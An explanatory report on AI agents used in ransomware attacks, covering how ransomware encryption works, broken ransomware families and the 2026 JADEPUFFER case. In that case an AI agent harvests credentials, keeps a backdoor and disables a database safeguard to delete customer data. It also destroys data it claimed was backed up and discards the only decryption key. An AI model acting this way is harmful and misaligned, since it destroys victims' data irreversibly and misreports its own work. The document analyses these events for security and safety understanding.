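# Misused AI agents that destroy more than their operators intended

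## AI agents in crime and conflict, and how ransomware is meant to work

In June 2026 an AI agent encrypted records on a database server and left a note demanding Bitcoin for their return. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) reports that nobody could have restored them. Clark directs threat research at Sysdig, a cloud security company. Demanding a ransom for unrecoverable records maklittle business sense, because a victim who learns that the attacker can't return them has no reason to pay, so whoever deployed the agent probably wanted something else.

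Cases in which misused AI agents destroy more than their operators intended are few and recent, and lie on the border between computer crime and AI safety. They come from the wider use of AI in cyberattacks, which is growing. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, cited security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-associated groups were using AI tools to assist in cyber operations. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a move from early experiments to industrial-scale use of generative models. The AI-generated summary of a September entry in an incident database, OECD's *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026), attributes to Google the finding that attackers increasingly use autonomous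 agents to steal credentials, compromise software suppliers and extort. Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell AI models or security products, which see the attacks first but also have a commercial interest in how serious the attacks look.

### Agents and their operators

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools to pursue a goal, which the operator writes. A program called a scaffold gives the model this goal and a list of tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it and returns the output, such as a list of files or an error message. The model reads the output and writes the next command. The loop ends when the model reports success, the operator stops it, or a limit on time or money runs out.

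The same kind of AI agent can repair a faulty program overnight for a software company or search a stranger's network for passwords. Bengio and colleagues define agents as systems that pursue goals "with little to no human oversight". In pursuing a goal, an agent may run hundreds of commands that the operator did not write and perhaps never read.

The operator is the person, group or state that gives an agent its goal and runs it, lawfully or not. The operator is usually not the developer, the company that trained the model, and may not be the paying customer either. Clark notes that an attacker who runs an agent on stolen credentials for a model service pays almost nothing.

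Reports of "autonomous" attacks can obscure the operator's role. Sysdig describes the June attack as driven from end to end by a language model, but in CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark says that a human set up and aimed the operation, supplied the servers behind it and chose the victim. The model took over the work at the keyboard. Because a person still wanted the attack to happen, it makes sense to ask which of its results that person wanted.

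### Three ways AI enters an attack

News coverage tends to use "AI attack" for very different things. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, a November 2026 study by the security company Bitdefender, Baciu divided them into AI-generated, AI-assisted and AI-operated attacks.

In an AI-generated attack, a model writes the malware, often in bulk. Bitdefender's example is APT36, a Pakistan-based group that spies mainly on the Indian government and its embassies. In *APT36*, Schipor, Vrabie and colleagues found that the group produced a new variant every day, often in little-used programming languages that security products recognise poorly, but still did the hacking manually. Much of the malware was badly made. One tool, built to steal passwords saved in web browsers, had a placeholder instead of the address of the attackers' server, so it could never have sent them any passwords.

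In AI-assisted attacks, skilled people remain in charge of the engineering and use the model to save time. *SilkParasite* (Zugec, 2026) describes one such campaign against governments in Central Asia, which used seven families of remote-access software, five of them previously undocumented. The code was carefully written apart from a few leftovers, including test functions and an encryption key whose value was an instruction to change it. Zugec attributes these leftovers to an AI coding assistant with only medium confidence, because a hurried human could have left them too.

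In an AI-operated attack, the model runs the intrusion, choosing and writing commands, reading the output and adjusting as a human attacker would. Baciu points out that this label describes who or what is conducting the attack, while the other two describe how somebody made the malware, so one operation can fit more than one label. Real cases can also be hard to classify. In the ransomware attack on a British school that prompted the division, it looked to Baciu as if a person chose the tasks and a model handled the retries.

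Only AI-operated attacks involve an agent in the sense used here. A fault in malware exists before anyone launches it, so the attacker can test for it. The attacker in the APT36 case didn't, and got nothing from the theft as a result. When an agent improvises during an intrusion, however, the fault can first appear on the victim's live system, in a command that nobody has run before.

### How ransomware is meant to work

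Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's data, turning it into what looks like noise, so that the attacker can sell the decryption key. The key is a secret value, and nobody can read the data again without it.

An early attempt at ransomware, the AIDS Information Trojan, posed as a program that estimated the user's risk of contracting AIDS. It scrambled the names of the files on the machine and demanded a fee to unscramble them. It used a symmetric key, meaning the same key scrambles and unscrambles, and stored that key inside the program. Anyone who took the program apart could undo the damage without paying.

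Young and Yung (1996), in *Cryptovirology*, showed that the difficulty was more general than one careless design. They assumed that the victim has the complete malicious program and no backup, and asked who can repair the damage. They proved that if computing power is unlimited, either both attacker and victim can recover the data or neither can. An extortionist needs to be able to recover the data when the victim cannot. Public-key cryptography makes this possible when computing power is limited, as it is in practice. It uses a public key to lock the data and a private key to unlock it, and working out the private key from the public one would take impossibly long. The victim can therefore study every line of the malware and still be unable to reverse what it did.

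Locking all the data directly with the public key would have two drawbacks for the attacker. It is slow, and a victim who bought the private key could publish it and free everyone else. Young and Yung's solution, which cryptographers call hybrid encryption, combines a fast symmetric key with a public-key pair:

1. Before the attack, the attacker generates a key pair, puts the public key *P* into the ransomware and keeps the private key *S*.
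2. On the victim's machine the ransomware generates a new random key *K* and encrypts the data *D* with it, which is quick. Only the scrambled version, *C* = Enc(*K*, *D*), remains on the disk.
3. The ransomware encrypts *K* itself with the public key, which gives a small locked packet, *W* = Enc(*P*, *K*). It then erases *K*.
4. A ransom note gives the victim *W* and a way to make contact.
5. The victim pays and sends *W* to the attacker.
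6. The attacker opens *W* with *S* and returns *K*, with which the victim turns *C* back into *D*.

The attacker never shares the private key, and because *K* is random for each victim, one victim's key can't decrypt another's files. Current ransomware follows the same plan. According to IEEE, the engineering society, it typically encrypts the files with AES, a symmetric cipher, then encrypts the AES key with RSA, a public-key system, and keeps the private key on the attacker's server.

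Recovering the data requires both *C* and *K*. Once the ransomware has erased *K*, the only way to get it back is with *W* and *S*. If the ransomware skips step 3 and nobody has saved *K* in some other way, there is no packet to open, and even the attacker cannot recover the data. If the attacker loses *S*, they can no longer restore the data of any victim whose packet depended on it, and better encryption only makes that loss more certain. The attacker also has to keep *S* secret, because once the police or a victim obtain it, nobody needs to pay.

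Young and Yung called their scheme a "reversible" denial of service and contrasted it with attacks that delete data for good. In a later retrospective, also titled *Cryptovirology*, they recall critics who insisted that the method gave an attacker nothing beyond what deleting the hard drive would. The ransomware trade that followed depends on the attack being reversible. Hollywood Presbyterian Medical Center paid $17,000 in bitcoin for restoration, and by the time of the retrospective, written after the WannaCry outbreak of May 2017, estimates put the industry at $1 billion a year. Some criminals had by then begun to sell ransomware as a service to others who carry out the attacks. The buyer gets the handling of keys along with the software and need not understand it. An agent that writes its own encryption during an intrusion has no such ready-made part unless the operator supplies one.

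### Threats to publish, and wipers

A recent backup defeats the scheme described above, as Young and Yung acknowledged from the start. A backup does not protect against extortion by publication, in which the attacker copies confidential files and threatens to release them unless the victim pays. This does not require encryption, but many gangs use both threats against the same victim.

A victim who pays for a decryption key can test whether it works, sometimes on a sample file before paying, but one who pays to prevent publication can never confirm that the attacker has deleted every copy. The attacker may be better able to check what the victim provides. In one variant that Young and Yung worked out in 1996, the victim hands over a confidential file instead of money. The ransomware seals a checksum of that file, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, inside the locked packet, so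 the attacker can tell if the victim has altered the file.

A wiper is software that destroys data with no means of recovery, by design or through a fault. That may suit a saboteur, such as a state that wants to disable an enemy's railway or ministry and has no interest in payment, but an extortionist who destroys the data has nothing to sell back. IEEE distinguishes ransomware by its purpose, which is a financial transaction and not the destruction of data. When purpose and effect differ, the name depends on which of them the classifier considers. *Ransomware*, an entry in a tracker kept by the security company WatchGuard, calls the June attack in effect a "wiper/pseudo-ransomware" because the victim can never recover the data. The entry attributes this to the encryption algorithm, while Clark attributes it to the missing key. The tracker's existing categories did not fully fit the case,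 so WatchGuard introduced a new type of ransomware, "Agentic". Neither label establishes what the operator intended, because a wiper disguised with a ransom note and genuine ransomware with a broken key leave the victim in much the same state.

### Where misuse meets misalignment

Discussions of AI risk usually separate intended harm from unintended harm. The first is misuse, in which an operator uses an AI system to do harm. The second includes misalignment, which is roughly a system's tendency to act against what people intend, and accidents, which can happen even when the system is trying to follow instructions. Bengio and colleagues treat malicious use and malfunctions as separate families of risk. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) divide risks by who, if anyone, intends harm. They define misuse as a user deliberately instructing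 the system to cause harm against the developer's intent, and misalignment as the system knowingly causing harm the developer did not intend. A mistake is harm the system causes without knowing it, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line that it doesn't know needs maintenance. They add that these areas overlap and that many real scenarios will combine them.

An AI agent that is supposed to hold data for ransom but destroys it instead is hard to classify as either misuse or malfunction. Judged by the developer's intent, the break-in, the ransom demand and the destruction are all equally misuse, because the developer wanted none of them. The destruction differs from the rest only when judged by the operator's intent. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines a malfunction as a failure to operate as the "developer or user" intended, and it allows misalignment to be relative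 to users as well as to developers or society. By those definitions, a criminal's agent can malfunction while carrying out a crime.

Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their technical programme because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, to make severe harm from mistakes unlikely. They were considering harm on the scale of humanity, and developers who take precautions. Their reasoning may not apply to a ransomware gang, which might not test its agent before deploying it.

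Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that deliberate misuse seems to require a good deal of alignment. They count a system as aligned, to a first approximation, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Operators need a system that reliably acts on their goals to carry out their plans with it, whether the plan is a dictatorship or something smaller. The paper is about hypothetical future AI that outperforms humans at virtually every intellectual task, though they think the trade-off between misalignment and misuse may exist in milder form for present systems. They also say that the necessary degree of alignment depends on the context. This matters for ransomware because an agent needs less alignment to break into a neglected server and scramble its contents than to do so in a way the operator can later reverse.

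An AI agent can destroy more than its operator intended without having hostile aims of its own. It may be trying to do exactly what the operator asked and get one step wrong. Investigators who have only the commands to go on may be unable to tell whether the agent made a mistake or intended the damage. The same kind of failure can happen in lawful use. A company's agent might accidentally delete customer records while tidying a database, just as a gang's agent might accidentally destroy the records the gang meant to sell back. In the gang's case, the accident happens during a crime, and most of the loss falls on the victim. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists misuse, crises of accountability and loss of control together as concerns about the same powerful agents.

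## What counts as unintended and as irreversible damage

A ransomware operator intends to make the victim's files unreadable and halt the business, so any claim of unintended damage has to specify which damage. Harm is unintended if the operator did not order it and would not have accepted it if asked beforehand.

The second condition, that the operator would have rejected the damage if asked beforehand, decides most cases because operators never list everything they don't want. Someone who tells an agent to encrypt a database and demand payment may not say whether to keep the key, so losing it counts as unintended if that person would have objected. The test is what the operator would have said before the attack. A gang that would have wrecked a hospital's records anyway, and regrets it only once the police investigate, intended the damage or at least accepted it. Damage that a gang would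 have rejected in advance is still unintended if the gang later accepts it, for instance because victims paid anyway. None of this excuses the operator or changes the victim's loss.

### Disguise, indifference, faulty tools and agents' choices

Destruction counts as intended when attackers want the data gone and add a ransom demand as cover, as the makers of NotPetya did in 2017. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Encrypted for Impact* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, covers both encryption for payment and encryption that makes data permanently inaccessible because nobody saved or transmitted the key. One of its examples is ThiefQuest, which encrypted files, deleted the originals and left a ransom note without contact details, so victims had no way to ask for a key.

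Damage that the operator foresaw and did not mind also falls outside the definition. *Towards Reversible Cyberattacks* (Rowe, 2010) gives a reason to expect a lot of it. Attackers tend to make cyberattacks stronger than necessary to be sure of success, because the software flaws they depend on could be fixed at any moment. An attacker who does this knowingly has accepted the extra damage. A gang that keeps using a decryption tool it knows fails for one victim in ten has also accepted those losses. Risk makes intent harder to judge, since an operator can accept a small chance of losing the data and still hate the result. It seems fairest to count the loss as accepted if the operator knew the rough odds, and as unintended if they had no idea.

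Unintended damage can come from a fault in a fixed tool or from an agent's choice, and the two leave different evidence and need different remedies. A fault in a fixed tool recurs at each victim. Anyone with a copy of the tool can look for the fault, and the author can fix it once for all later attacks. An agent's choice may never recur, because it responds to whatever the agent found on one network. The evidence of it is the record of commands, if one exists. To prevent a repeat, the operator has to change the instructions, the model or the supervision, and can't be certain the change will work.

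An agent that writes its own encryption during a break-in and fails to save the key has made a choice that caused the loss, whereas one that launches a gang's faulty encryption program exactly as told has not. Real attacks can mix human and model decisions. In the school attack that Baciu investigated, for example, an analyst would also have to work out whether the person or the model chose a given command.

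### Who can undo the damage

The victim of an attack can sometimes undo the damage by restoring backups, and the attacker can sometimes undo it with a decryption key. Damage counts as irreversible here only if nobody can undo it.

Whether damage is irreversible depends on the victim as well as on the malware. A company with a recent backup stored elsewhere may lose only a week to a program that would otherwise destroy its records for good. Attackers know this and go after the backups first. VECT 2.0, a ransomware program discussed below, deletes the earlier versions of files that Windows keeps and, on Linux, shuts down backup software. MITRE advises storing backups off the system for this reason.

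Attackers' mistakes can also weaken the encryption, which occasionally allows outsiders to help victims recover their data. Antipov (2026) describes in *Деньги на бочку, а в бочке пусто* how the Chinese company 360 Digital Security built a decryption tool for an early version of the ransomware SnowSoul in November 2025. Check Point's *HYFLOCK Ransomware Evolution and Encryption Weaknesses* (2026) describes partial recovery options for another family. It can therefore be premature to call data lost. The specialists Antipov cites advise victims to keep the encrypted files, copies of the computer's memory and any temporary files, and to test any decryption tool on copies of the files. But waiting for a tool won't help if decryption requires a long random number that no machine ever stored.

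Publication leaves the owner with the data but irreversibly destroys its secrecy. An attacker can still delete stolen files that haven't been released, but once strangers have downloaded them, neither the attacker nor the victim can recall the copies. In January 2026 the Sicarii ransomware group advertised data from a Greek manufacturer on a public file-sharing service. According to Check Point Research's *Sicarii Ransomware* (2026), the links quickly expired. That stopped further downloads from those links but could not retrieve copies already saved. Extortionists usually publish on purpose, to punish a victim who won't pay. Publication could also be unintended, for example if an agent stored stolen files somewhere it wrongly took to be private. If that happened, the operator would also lose the threat of publication as leverage.

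### Attacks designed to be reversible

Rowe, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, wanted states to design cyberattacks so that the attacker could repair them quickly after a conflict and the victim could not repair them sooner. This is close to what Young and Yung had worked out for extortion, but Rowe's motive was the law of war, which forbids attacks whose effects the attacker cannot control or which harm civilians disproportionately. He proposed four techniques:

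- The attacker encrypts programs or data and decrypts them when hostilities end.
- The attacker rearranges the contents of a system according to a secret plan, then applies the same steps backwards.
- The attacker intercepts data on its way to the victim, stores it and returns it later.
- The attacker fakes the damage, for instance with false error messages, and later reveals the deception.

Damage from encryption, rearrangement or interception can be reversed only if the attacker keeps the key, the plan of the rearrangement or the withheld data. Rowe observes that the rearrangement can be as elaborate as the attacker likes, as long as somebody records it carefully. If the attacker loses that record, the damage becomes as permanent as a wiper's.

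States would have some reasons to make their attacks reversible. A state can partly withdraw an attack that turns out too powerful, it pays less in reparations, and an enemy who retaliates may also choose reversible methods. Rowe suggests that a neutral party such as the United Nations could hold the keys, and could repair two countries' systems in alternating stages so that neither gained an advantage. He also wants attackers to sign their attacks so that the victim knows who can reverse them. Rowe's *War Crimes from Cyber-Weapons* also considers self-attribution, reversibility and more precise targeting. A ransomware gang has a commercial reason to keep its attacks reversible, but if it loses a key, there is no neutral keyholder to supply it.

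Rowe acknowledges that reversing a cyberattack does not undo all of its harm. If a computer controls a hospital patient's respirator and an attack delays it, the patient may die, and restoring the software afterwards cannot undo that. During Russia's invasion of Georgia in August 2008, attackers flooded Georgian government and news websites with traffic. Repairing the sites was fairly simple once the attacks stopped, but in the meantime the government could not tell citizens what to do, and Rowe counts the lost opportunities as permanent damage. Victims may also distrust their computers for a long time afterwards.

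Delay also makes damage harder to reverse. A victim may disconnect the machines that the attacker needs to reach, or load the wrong backups and make matters worse. And an attacker may be slow to stop. Rowe thinks that if Georgia had surrendered midway, the attacks would probably have continued for quite a while, because their organisers had coordinated them during planning rather than execution.

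He raises the objection that reversible weapons weaken the deterrents to attacking and so may encourage attacks, but he replies that outrage, sanctions and counterattack would still deter states. He supports this reply, like the rest of the paper, with argument alone, and reports no trial of any of the four techniques. The paper's most useful lesson for classifying damage is that a single attack can do both reversible and irreversible harm. For example, a decryption key may restore a hospital's files but can't undo the cancellation of operations.

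### Three tests of intent

Investigators can often tell from the malware alone that damage is irreversible, but they can rarely tell whether the operator intended it. Criminals' own accounts of what they intended are weak evidence.

**Did the damage cost the operator money or defeat the purpose?** People seldom set out to ruin their own plans, so destruction that leaves an extortionist with nothing to sell is probably a mistake. This test works only if the investigator knows the operator's purpose. If the ransom demand was a disguise, the operator lost nothing from the destruction. The loss may also come later, because a victim who pays before discovering the fault has still paid.

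Operators who did not want the damage have a reason to change their method afterwards. Researchers can look for such changes by comparing successive versions of a program, as Check Point did with four generations of HYFLOCK. Gangs do revise their encryption; MITRE records that early versions of BlackByte used one common key, while later versions gave each victim a different one. A repair is good evidence that the operator did not want the fault, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that the fault was welcome, since the operator may not know that anything is wrong.

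If the instructions survive, they can establish what an operator ordered, but they are less reliable for showing what the operator would have accepted, unless the operator wrote that down. For an agent, the instructions would be the operator's written goal and the log of what followed. For a fixed tool, the nearest equivalents are source code, menus and help text, which show what the author was trying to build.

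### Sicarii

Sicarii began advertising for partners in December 2025, offering its ransomware as a service. Researchers at Halcyon, an anti-ransomware company, found that each time the malware runs, it creates a new pair of keys on the victim's machine, encrypts with them and discards the private key needed for decryption, according to Computer Weekly's *Broken decryptor leaves Sicarii ransomware victims adrift*. The gang has no master key that works, so it cannot restore the files. "Don't pay a Sicarii ransom," Halcyon's Cynthia Kaiser advised. The flaw was easy to overlook even for professionals, and Check Point Research's detailed study of 14 January credited the malware with a working extortion capability without noting the discarded key.

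The group's spokesman told Check Point Research that it had hit three to six victims in about a month and that all of them had paid, in one case about $10,000 after negotiation. If that is true, the fault, which seems bad for business, had not yet cost the group any money. But nobody has verified the claim, and it fits badly with the spokesman's later remark that the Greek manufacturer, the first victim the group named publicly, was "just a test".

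The group's purpose is also in doubt. It presented itself as Israeli, with Hebrew slogans and extremist symbols, and offered incentives for attacks on Arab or Muslim states. But its Hebrew looked machine-translated, while its English and Russian were fluent. Check Point Research raises the possibility of a false flag, an operation staged to implicate someone else. If the group's real aim was to damage Israel's reputation, it would have had little reason to care whether victims could recover their files.

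Some of Sicarii's destruction was deliberate. The program also installs a script that runs when the computer next starts, corrupts the files needed for startup, performs disk-wiping operations and shuts the machine down. Check Point Research interprets this as a way to prolong the disruption and add pressure. If the wiping reached the encrypted files, even a correct key would not have recovered them, which suggests that the operators did not care much about giving data back.

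There is little evidence about whether the method later changed. Halcyon told victims to assume that payment would fail unless someone independently confirmed a correction. Samples are available for comparison. Over several months, one account uploaded about 250 files to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, and most were apparently variants of Sicarii or programs for loading it. The same account uploaded a source code file in October 2025, before the group had announced itself. That file is closer to surviving instructions than what investigators usually get, although code shows what a program does and only indirectly why.

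The uploads support the simplest explanation, which is carelessness. Experienced criminals don't upload unfinished work to a service that security companies watch, and this group's spokesman also asked in public chats for ransomware that runs on phones. People this careless could easily have mishandled a key. The loss of the key was probably a mistake, but the deliberate wiping and the doubtful motive leave a real possibility that the group didn't care.

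### VECT 2.0

VECT, another ransomware service, appeared in December 2025, and version 2.0 followed in February. Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026), published in April, traces its fault to how the malware handles nonces. A nonce is a random number that a cipher uses once. It doesn't have to be secret, but decryption requires both it and the key, so the program has to save it.

For a file of up to 128 KB, VECT encrypts the whole file with one nonce and appends the nonce to the end, so the file can be decrypted. For a larger file, it encrypts only four 32 KB pieces, at the beginning and at the quarter, half and three-quarter marks, which is much faster. Each piece gets its own nonce, but each new nonce overwrites the previous one in memory, so only the fourth is left to append to the file. The other three are lost, and because they were random, the gang cannot reconstruct them.

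The program destroys three 32 KB pieces of each large file, or 96 KB in all. Check Point Research and RansomLook's *VECT 2.0 Ransomware*, a separate analysis of one Windows sample, both describe a layout in which the program encrypts four pieces and leaves everything between them unencrypted. Check Point Research also writes at one point that the first three quarters of every large file are unrecoverable, and *VECT 2.0 Ransomware* gives a similar figure of roughly 75 per cent, but that is true only of files just over the size limit. For a 1 MB file the loss is about 9 per cent, and for a large database it is a tiny fraction. Losing 96 KB can still make a file useless, since databases and disk images often keep the information needed to open the rest at the beginning. A specialist might salvage part of such a file, but nobody can restore all of it.

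Small files in the sample that RansomLook examined can be recovered without paying. The program uses the same built-in key for every file on every machine, so anyone who extracts that key can decrypt the small files. The gang could not repair the large ones, so with that build it had little to offer victims in return for a ransom.

The harm to VECT's operators looks considerable. They wanted to operate at scale, and had announced a partnership with TeamPCP, a group that had compromised widely used software packages, and offered membership to every registered user of BreachForums, a criminal forum. A service that cannot return databases will struggle to keep such partners. In the ransom note, the operators also threaten to publish stolen data, which might still bring in money. But RansomLook found no code for stealing data in its sample, and when Check Point Research gained access to the group's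 software builder, the data theft tool was listed but not yet available.

The rest of the program makes it more likely that the gang didn't know about the fault, but one detail of the note could suggest that it did. The note offers victims a trial decryption of up to four small files, and small files are the only ones VECT can decrypt. A gang that knew about the fault would make this offer, but so would a gang that didn't want to give away anything valuable for free.

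VECT's developers advertised three encryption speeds, but the program reads the user's choice and ignores it. They also tried to disguise some of its text, but applied the method twice, which undid it. It is implausible that someone building a wiper would write a working routine for small files and append a nonce to the large ones. The original instructions are not public, but these design details are good evidence that VECT's developers meant the files to be recoverable. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Flaw Turns Vect Ransomware into Data Destroying Wiper* also calls the file-destroying bug "likely an unintended coding error".

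It is unclear whether the operators later changed the method. Check Point Research found the same fault in a sample older than version 2.0 and reported in April that nobody had corrected it. Until then, the program's developers may not have known about it. In July, Palmer (2026) reported in *Warning Over "Industrialized" Cyber-Attacks by Ransomware Gang* that the security company Sophos had found at least one confirmed VECT attack that used passwords or other credentials stolen by TeamPCP. Palmer does not say whether the gang had repaired the program by then. This affects the classification, because a gang that keeps using the faulty version after reading about the fault in the press has accepted the damage. Damage from the same code could therefore have been unintended in March but tolerated in July.

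### The link to AI, and a human baseline

Both cases have a reputation as AI blunders, but the evidence for this is thin. Halcyon assesses "with moderate confidence" that Sicarii's developers may have used AI tools, which it says could have contributed to the error. The spokesman told Check Point Research that the group had used AI, but for its website.

The case for VECT is weaker still. Its versions for Linux and VMware's ESXi server software refuse to run in countries of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and their list includes Ukraine. Most ransomware services dropped Ukraine from such lists in 2022, when Russia began its full-scale invasion. Check Point Research suggests that either a language model wrote the code and had learned from older text to include Ukraine, or VECT's developers reused an old program. Neither explanation concerns the lost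 nonces. Tom's Hardware later reported in the headline of *Ransomware accidentally destroys all files larger than 128KB, preventing decryption* that VECT's code was "likely partly vibe coded with AI or used an old code base". Vibe coding means having a model write software and accepting the result with little checking.

Even if AI wrote the faulty code in Sicarii and VECT, both would still be fixed tools, and no agent chose to discard a key during an attack. These cases show that groups run by people also destroy data they probably meant to sell back.

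In December 2026 Antipov reported that Check Point had found similar defects in SnowSoul and QingLong, two programs from one criminal operation. One version of QingLong deletes the original file after checking only that the encrypted copy has the right marker and exceeds a minimum size, so a damaged copy can pass. Another build overwrites the original before saving the information needed for decryption, so any interruption between the two steps can lose the data. Check Point demonstrated this by studying the code and running laboratory tests, not by examining victims' files. Antipov blames the criminals' technical incompetence and does not mention AI.

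Given this record, an agent losing a key, as one did in the June 2026 attack, doesn't by itself show that agents are less reliable than criminals who do the work themselves. To show that, we would need to know how often each destroys data by mistake. We can't get those rates from the published cases, because researchers write up the broken programs they find and nobody counts the attacks in which the key worked.

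Whatever the rate, victims are harder to warn if an agent writes new encryption for each break-in. Kaiser could warn every Sicarii victim at once because the fault was in the program used against all of them. When the encryption is new each time, a mistake found at one victim is little evidence about the next, and somebody has to examine each attack before the victim can know whether paying would achieve anything.

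## The JADEPUFFER ransomware case of 2026

Sysdig closely examined one such attack, from late June 2026, and published much of the code that the agent wrote. Clark calls the operator JADEPUFFER. Nearly everything known about the attack comes from Clark's report of 1 July and later interviews.

### The attack in order

The agent got in through Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications on language models. A flaw in older versions lets anyone on the internet run programs on the server without logging in. According to The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation*, Langflow's developers fixed the flaw in April 2025, so this server had gone more than a year without the update.

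Once inside, the agent searched for anything that would give it access to other systems, including keys for model providers, cloud passwords, database logins and cryptocurrency wallets. It copied Langflow's own database, looked through the results and deleted its working files. It then scanned the internal network, found a file store that still had its default password and took a file of credentials from it. To keep a way back in, it set the server to contact the attacker's machine every 30 minutes.

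The main target was a second server, also exposed to the internet, which the agent reached from the first. It ran a MySQL database and Nacos, a service that stores the settings other programs need to find and work with one another. The agent logged in to the database with full administrative rights, using a password that Sysdig had not seen it find. It took over Nacos by creating an administrator account. It also spent about eight minutes looking for a way to get from the database into the machine running it, but Clark does not report that it succeeded.

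The agent then wrote a short program that generated a random key, made an encrypted copy of 1,342 configuration records and deleted the originals, along with the table that held their earlier versions. It left the ransom note as a new table in the database, with a Bitcoin address and an email address, and posted the note again two minutes later with the exact number of records. The note also listed customer data and personal information as encrypted, but the published code encrypts only the configuration records.

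The agent deleted the customer data. It first deleted rows, then whole databases, some with names that refer to customers and users (Sysdig partly redacted these names). The published code does not make an encrypted copy of the databases before deleting them.

### Who was at the keyboard

Clark's first evidence that a model wrote the commands is the code. The agent sent more than 600 separate programs in a short time, full of plain-English comments explaining the purpose of each step, which databases would give the best return and which was the largest. People rarely annotate a command they will use only once, but language models do it by default.

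The timing supports the same conclusion. The agent created its Nacos administrator account and then failed to log in with it, probably because the stored password was blank. Twelve seconds later, it tried the service's default login and prepared a simpler password. Thirty-one seconds after the failed login, it ran a 15-line correction that addressed the actual fault by deleting the account and rebuilding it with a different method, which worked. Later, when a link between two databases blocked a deletion, the agent's next program switched off the check responsible, deleted the database and switched the check back on.

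Clark also reports that, in sessions weeks apart, the agent read text planted on the target and responded in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. An ordinary scanning program would have ignored the text, so this could be the best evidence of a model, but Clark does not describe the text or the response. The last item on Clark's list is the Bitcoin address in the ransom note. It is evidence of a model only if the model made it up, and Clark leaves open whether it did.

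All this makes it very likely that a model wrote the commands, but it is weaker evidence that no person stepped in. A person could not have diagnosed the fault and written the correction by hand in thirty-one seconds, but could have approved a correction that a model had written. Just before the encryption, the agent wrote a marker recording that it had finished cleaning up, and Clark interprets this as an agent "signaling readiness to proceed". If a person was waiting for that signal, they could have ordered the encryption.

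Some accounts give the human operator little or no role. WatchGuard, which relies on Sysdig's research, describes the agent as working "without human intervention". But Clark told CyberScoop that a human had chosen the victim and supplied the servers, including one for stolen data. The database password probably came from a person too. CyberScoop takes it as a sign of an earlier break-in, and in ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*, Clark confirms that a human found the initial credentials, although his own report lists their origin as unknown. By late August, the notes to a Microsoft podcast featuring Clark described the attack as "one of the first documented cases" of its kind and mentioned that a threat actor had directed it.

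Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, who complains that people now use the name JADEPUFFER for the agent, though Sysdig gave it to the operator. Walton worries that this shifts the blame from a person who can be held accountable to a piece of software.

Everyone who has looked at the case closely agrees that a person picked the target and a model did the technical work. It is still unclear whether the person or the model decided to encrypt the records and delete the databases, which matters for judging intent.

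### A lost key, a missing backup and a borrowed address

The operation had three serious faults as extortion. The first was that the program generated the encryption key at random and printed it once, but did not save it or send it anywhere. Standard ransomware encrypts this key so that the attacker can recover it later, but the agent skipped that step.

The second concerns the deleted databases. In a comment in its own code, the agent described their data as "already backed up" to a particular server. That server's address appears nowhere else in the material Sysdig captured, and Clark found no evidence that the agent had copied anything to it. An extortionist bluffing about holding copies would put the claim in the ransom note, but the published note does not mention copies, and the victim had no reason to see the code comment. The operator may have told the agent that a backup existed,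 or the data may have been copied without Sysdig seeing it. The model may also have made up the backup and then deleted the databases as if it were real.

The third fault is the payment address, which is identical to an example that appears throughout Bitcoin's developer documentation, and so throughout the text that language models train on. The address also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin in 737 transactions. Its owner has moved every deposit out immediately, so the balance is zero.

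Clark offers two explanations. In the first, the model reproduced the address from its training data, and the wallet belongs to a stranger who collects whatever people send there. In the second, the operator controls the wallet and gave the agent its address, which happens to match the documentation. A chance match is very hard to believe, because an address of this type encodes a 160-bit number derived by hashing, and the odds of a new wallet matching a given example are negligible. For the second explanation to hold, the operator would have to be whoever controls the example wallet.

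A third possibility is that the operator copied the example address as a placeholder and forgot to replace it. Brandefense's *Agentic Ransomware* (2026) attributes the address to the agent and argues that a human would not have made such an error. That seems to overestimate how careful humans are, since APT36 left a placeholder in its password stealer.

The payment address is better evidence of a mistake than the missing key, because an extortionist who plans to cheat the victim does not need a key but still needs to receive the money. The fault may have been less damaging than it looks, however. The note also gave an email address, and an operator who answered messages there could have sent the correct payment details.

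### What was lost, and whether anyone could recover it

The Langflow server was probably a honeypot, a machine that researchers deliberately leave open to watch attackers. Clark never says so outright, but the report says one stolen file landed "inside the jail", where the system logged it as a captured artifact, and somebody had planted text for the attacker to read. The server was also still open, with the same flaw, when the operator came back after Sysdig had published its findings, which would be very negligent of a real company. Sysdig has used deliberately misconfigured honeypots in other research. If this was one, the files and passwords the agent stole there were bait, and their loss harmed nobody.

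The database server seems to have been a working system rather than a honeypot. Clark calls it the victim's production server and hides the names of its databases, as one would to protect a real organisation. A researcher building a fake would also have had little reason to fill it with 1,342 configuration records or to link databases so that one blocked the deletion of another. The two servers may well have had different owners, in which case the agent used the honeypot to reach someone else's machine.

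Sysdig seems to have watched the second server only indirectly, by capturing the commands sent through the first server and some of the responses. It has not named the victim. In July, The Decoder found no confirmation from the victim, the police or any other security company, and noted that Sysdig sells products for detecting such attacks. Brandefense still described the case as a single company's account when it updated its article in October. Real data was probably lost, but Sysdig's account is the only public evidence of this. Outsiders also don't know whether the victim had backups, so we can't say the damage was irreversible, only that the attacker seems to have had no way to undo it.

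Even that depends on what became of the printed key. Clark calls it unrecoverable, but there are two places where it might have survived.

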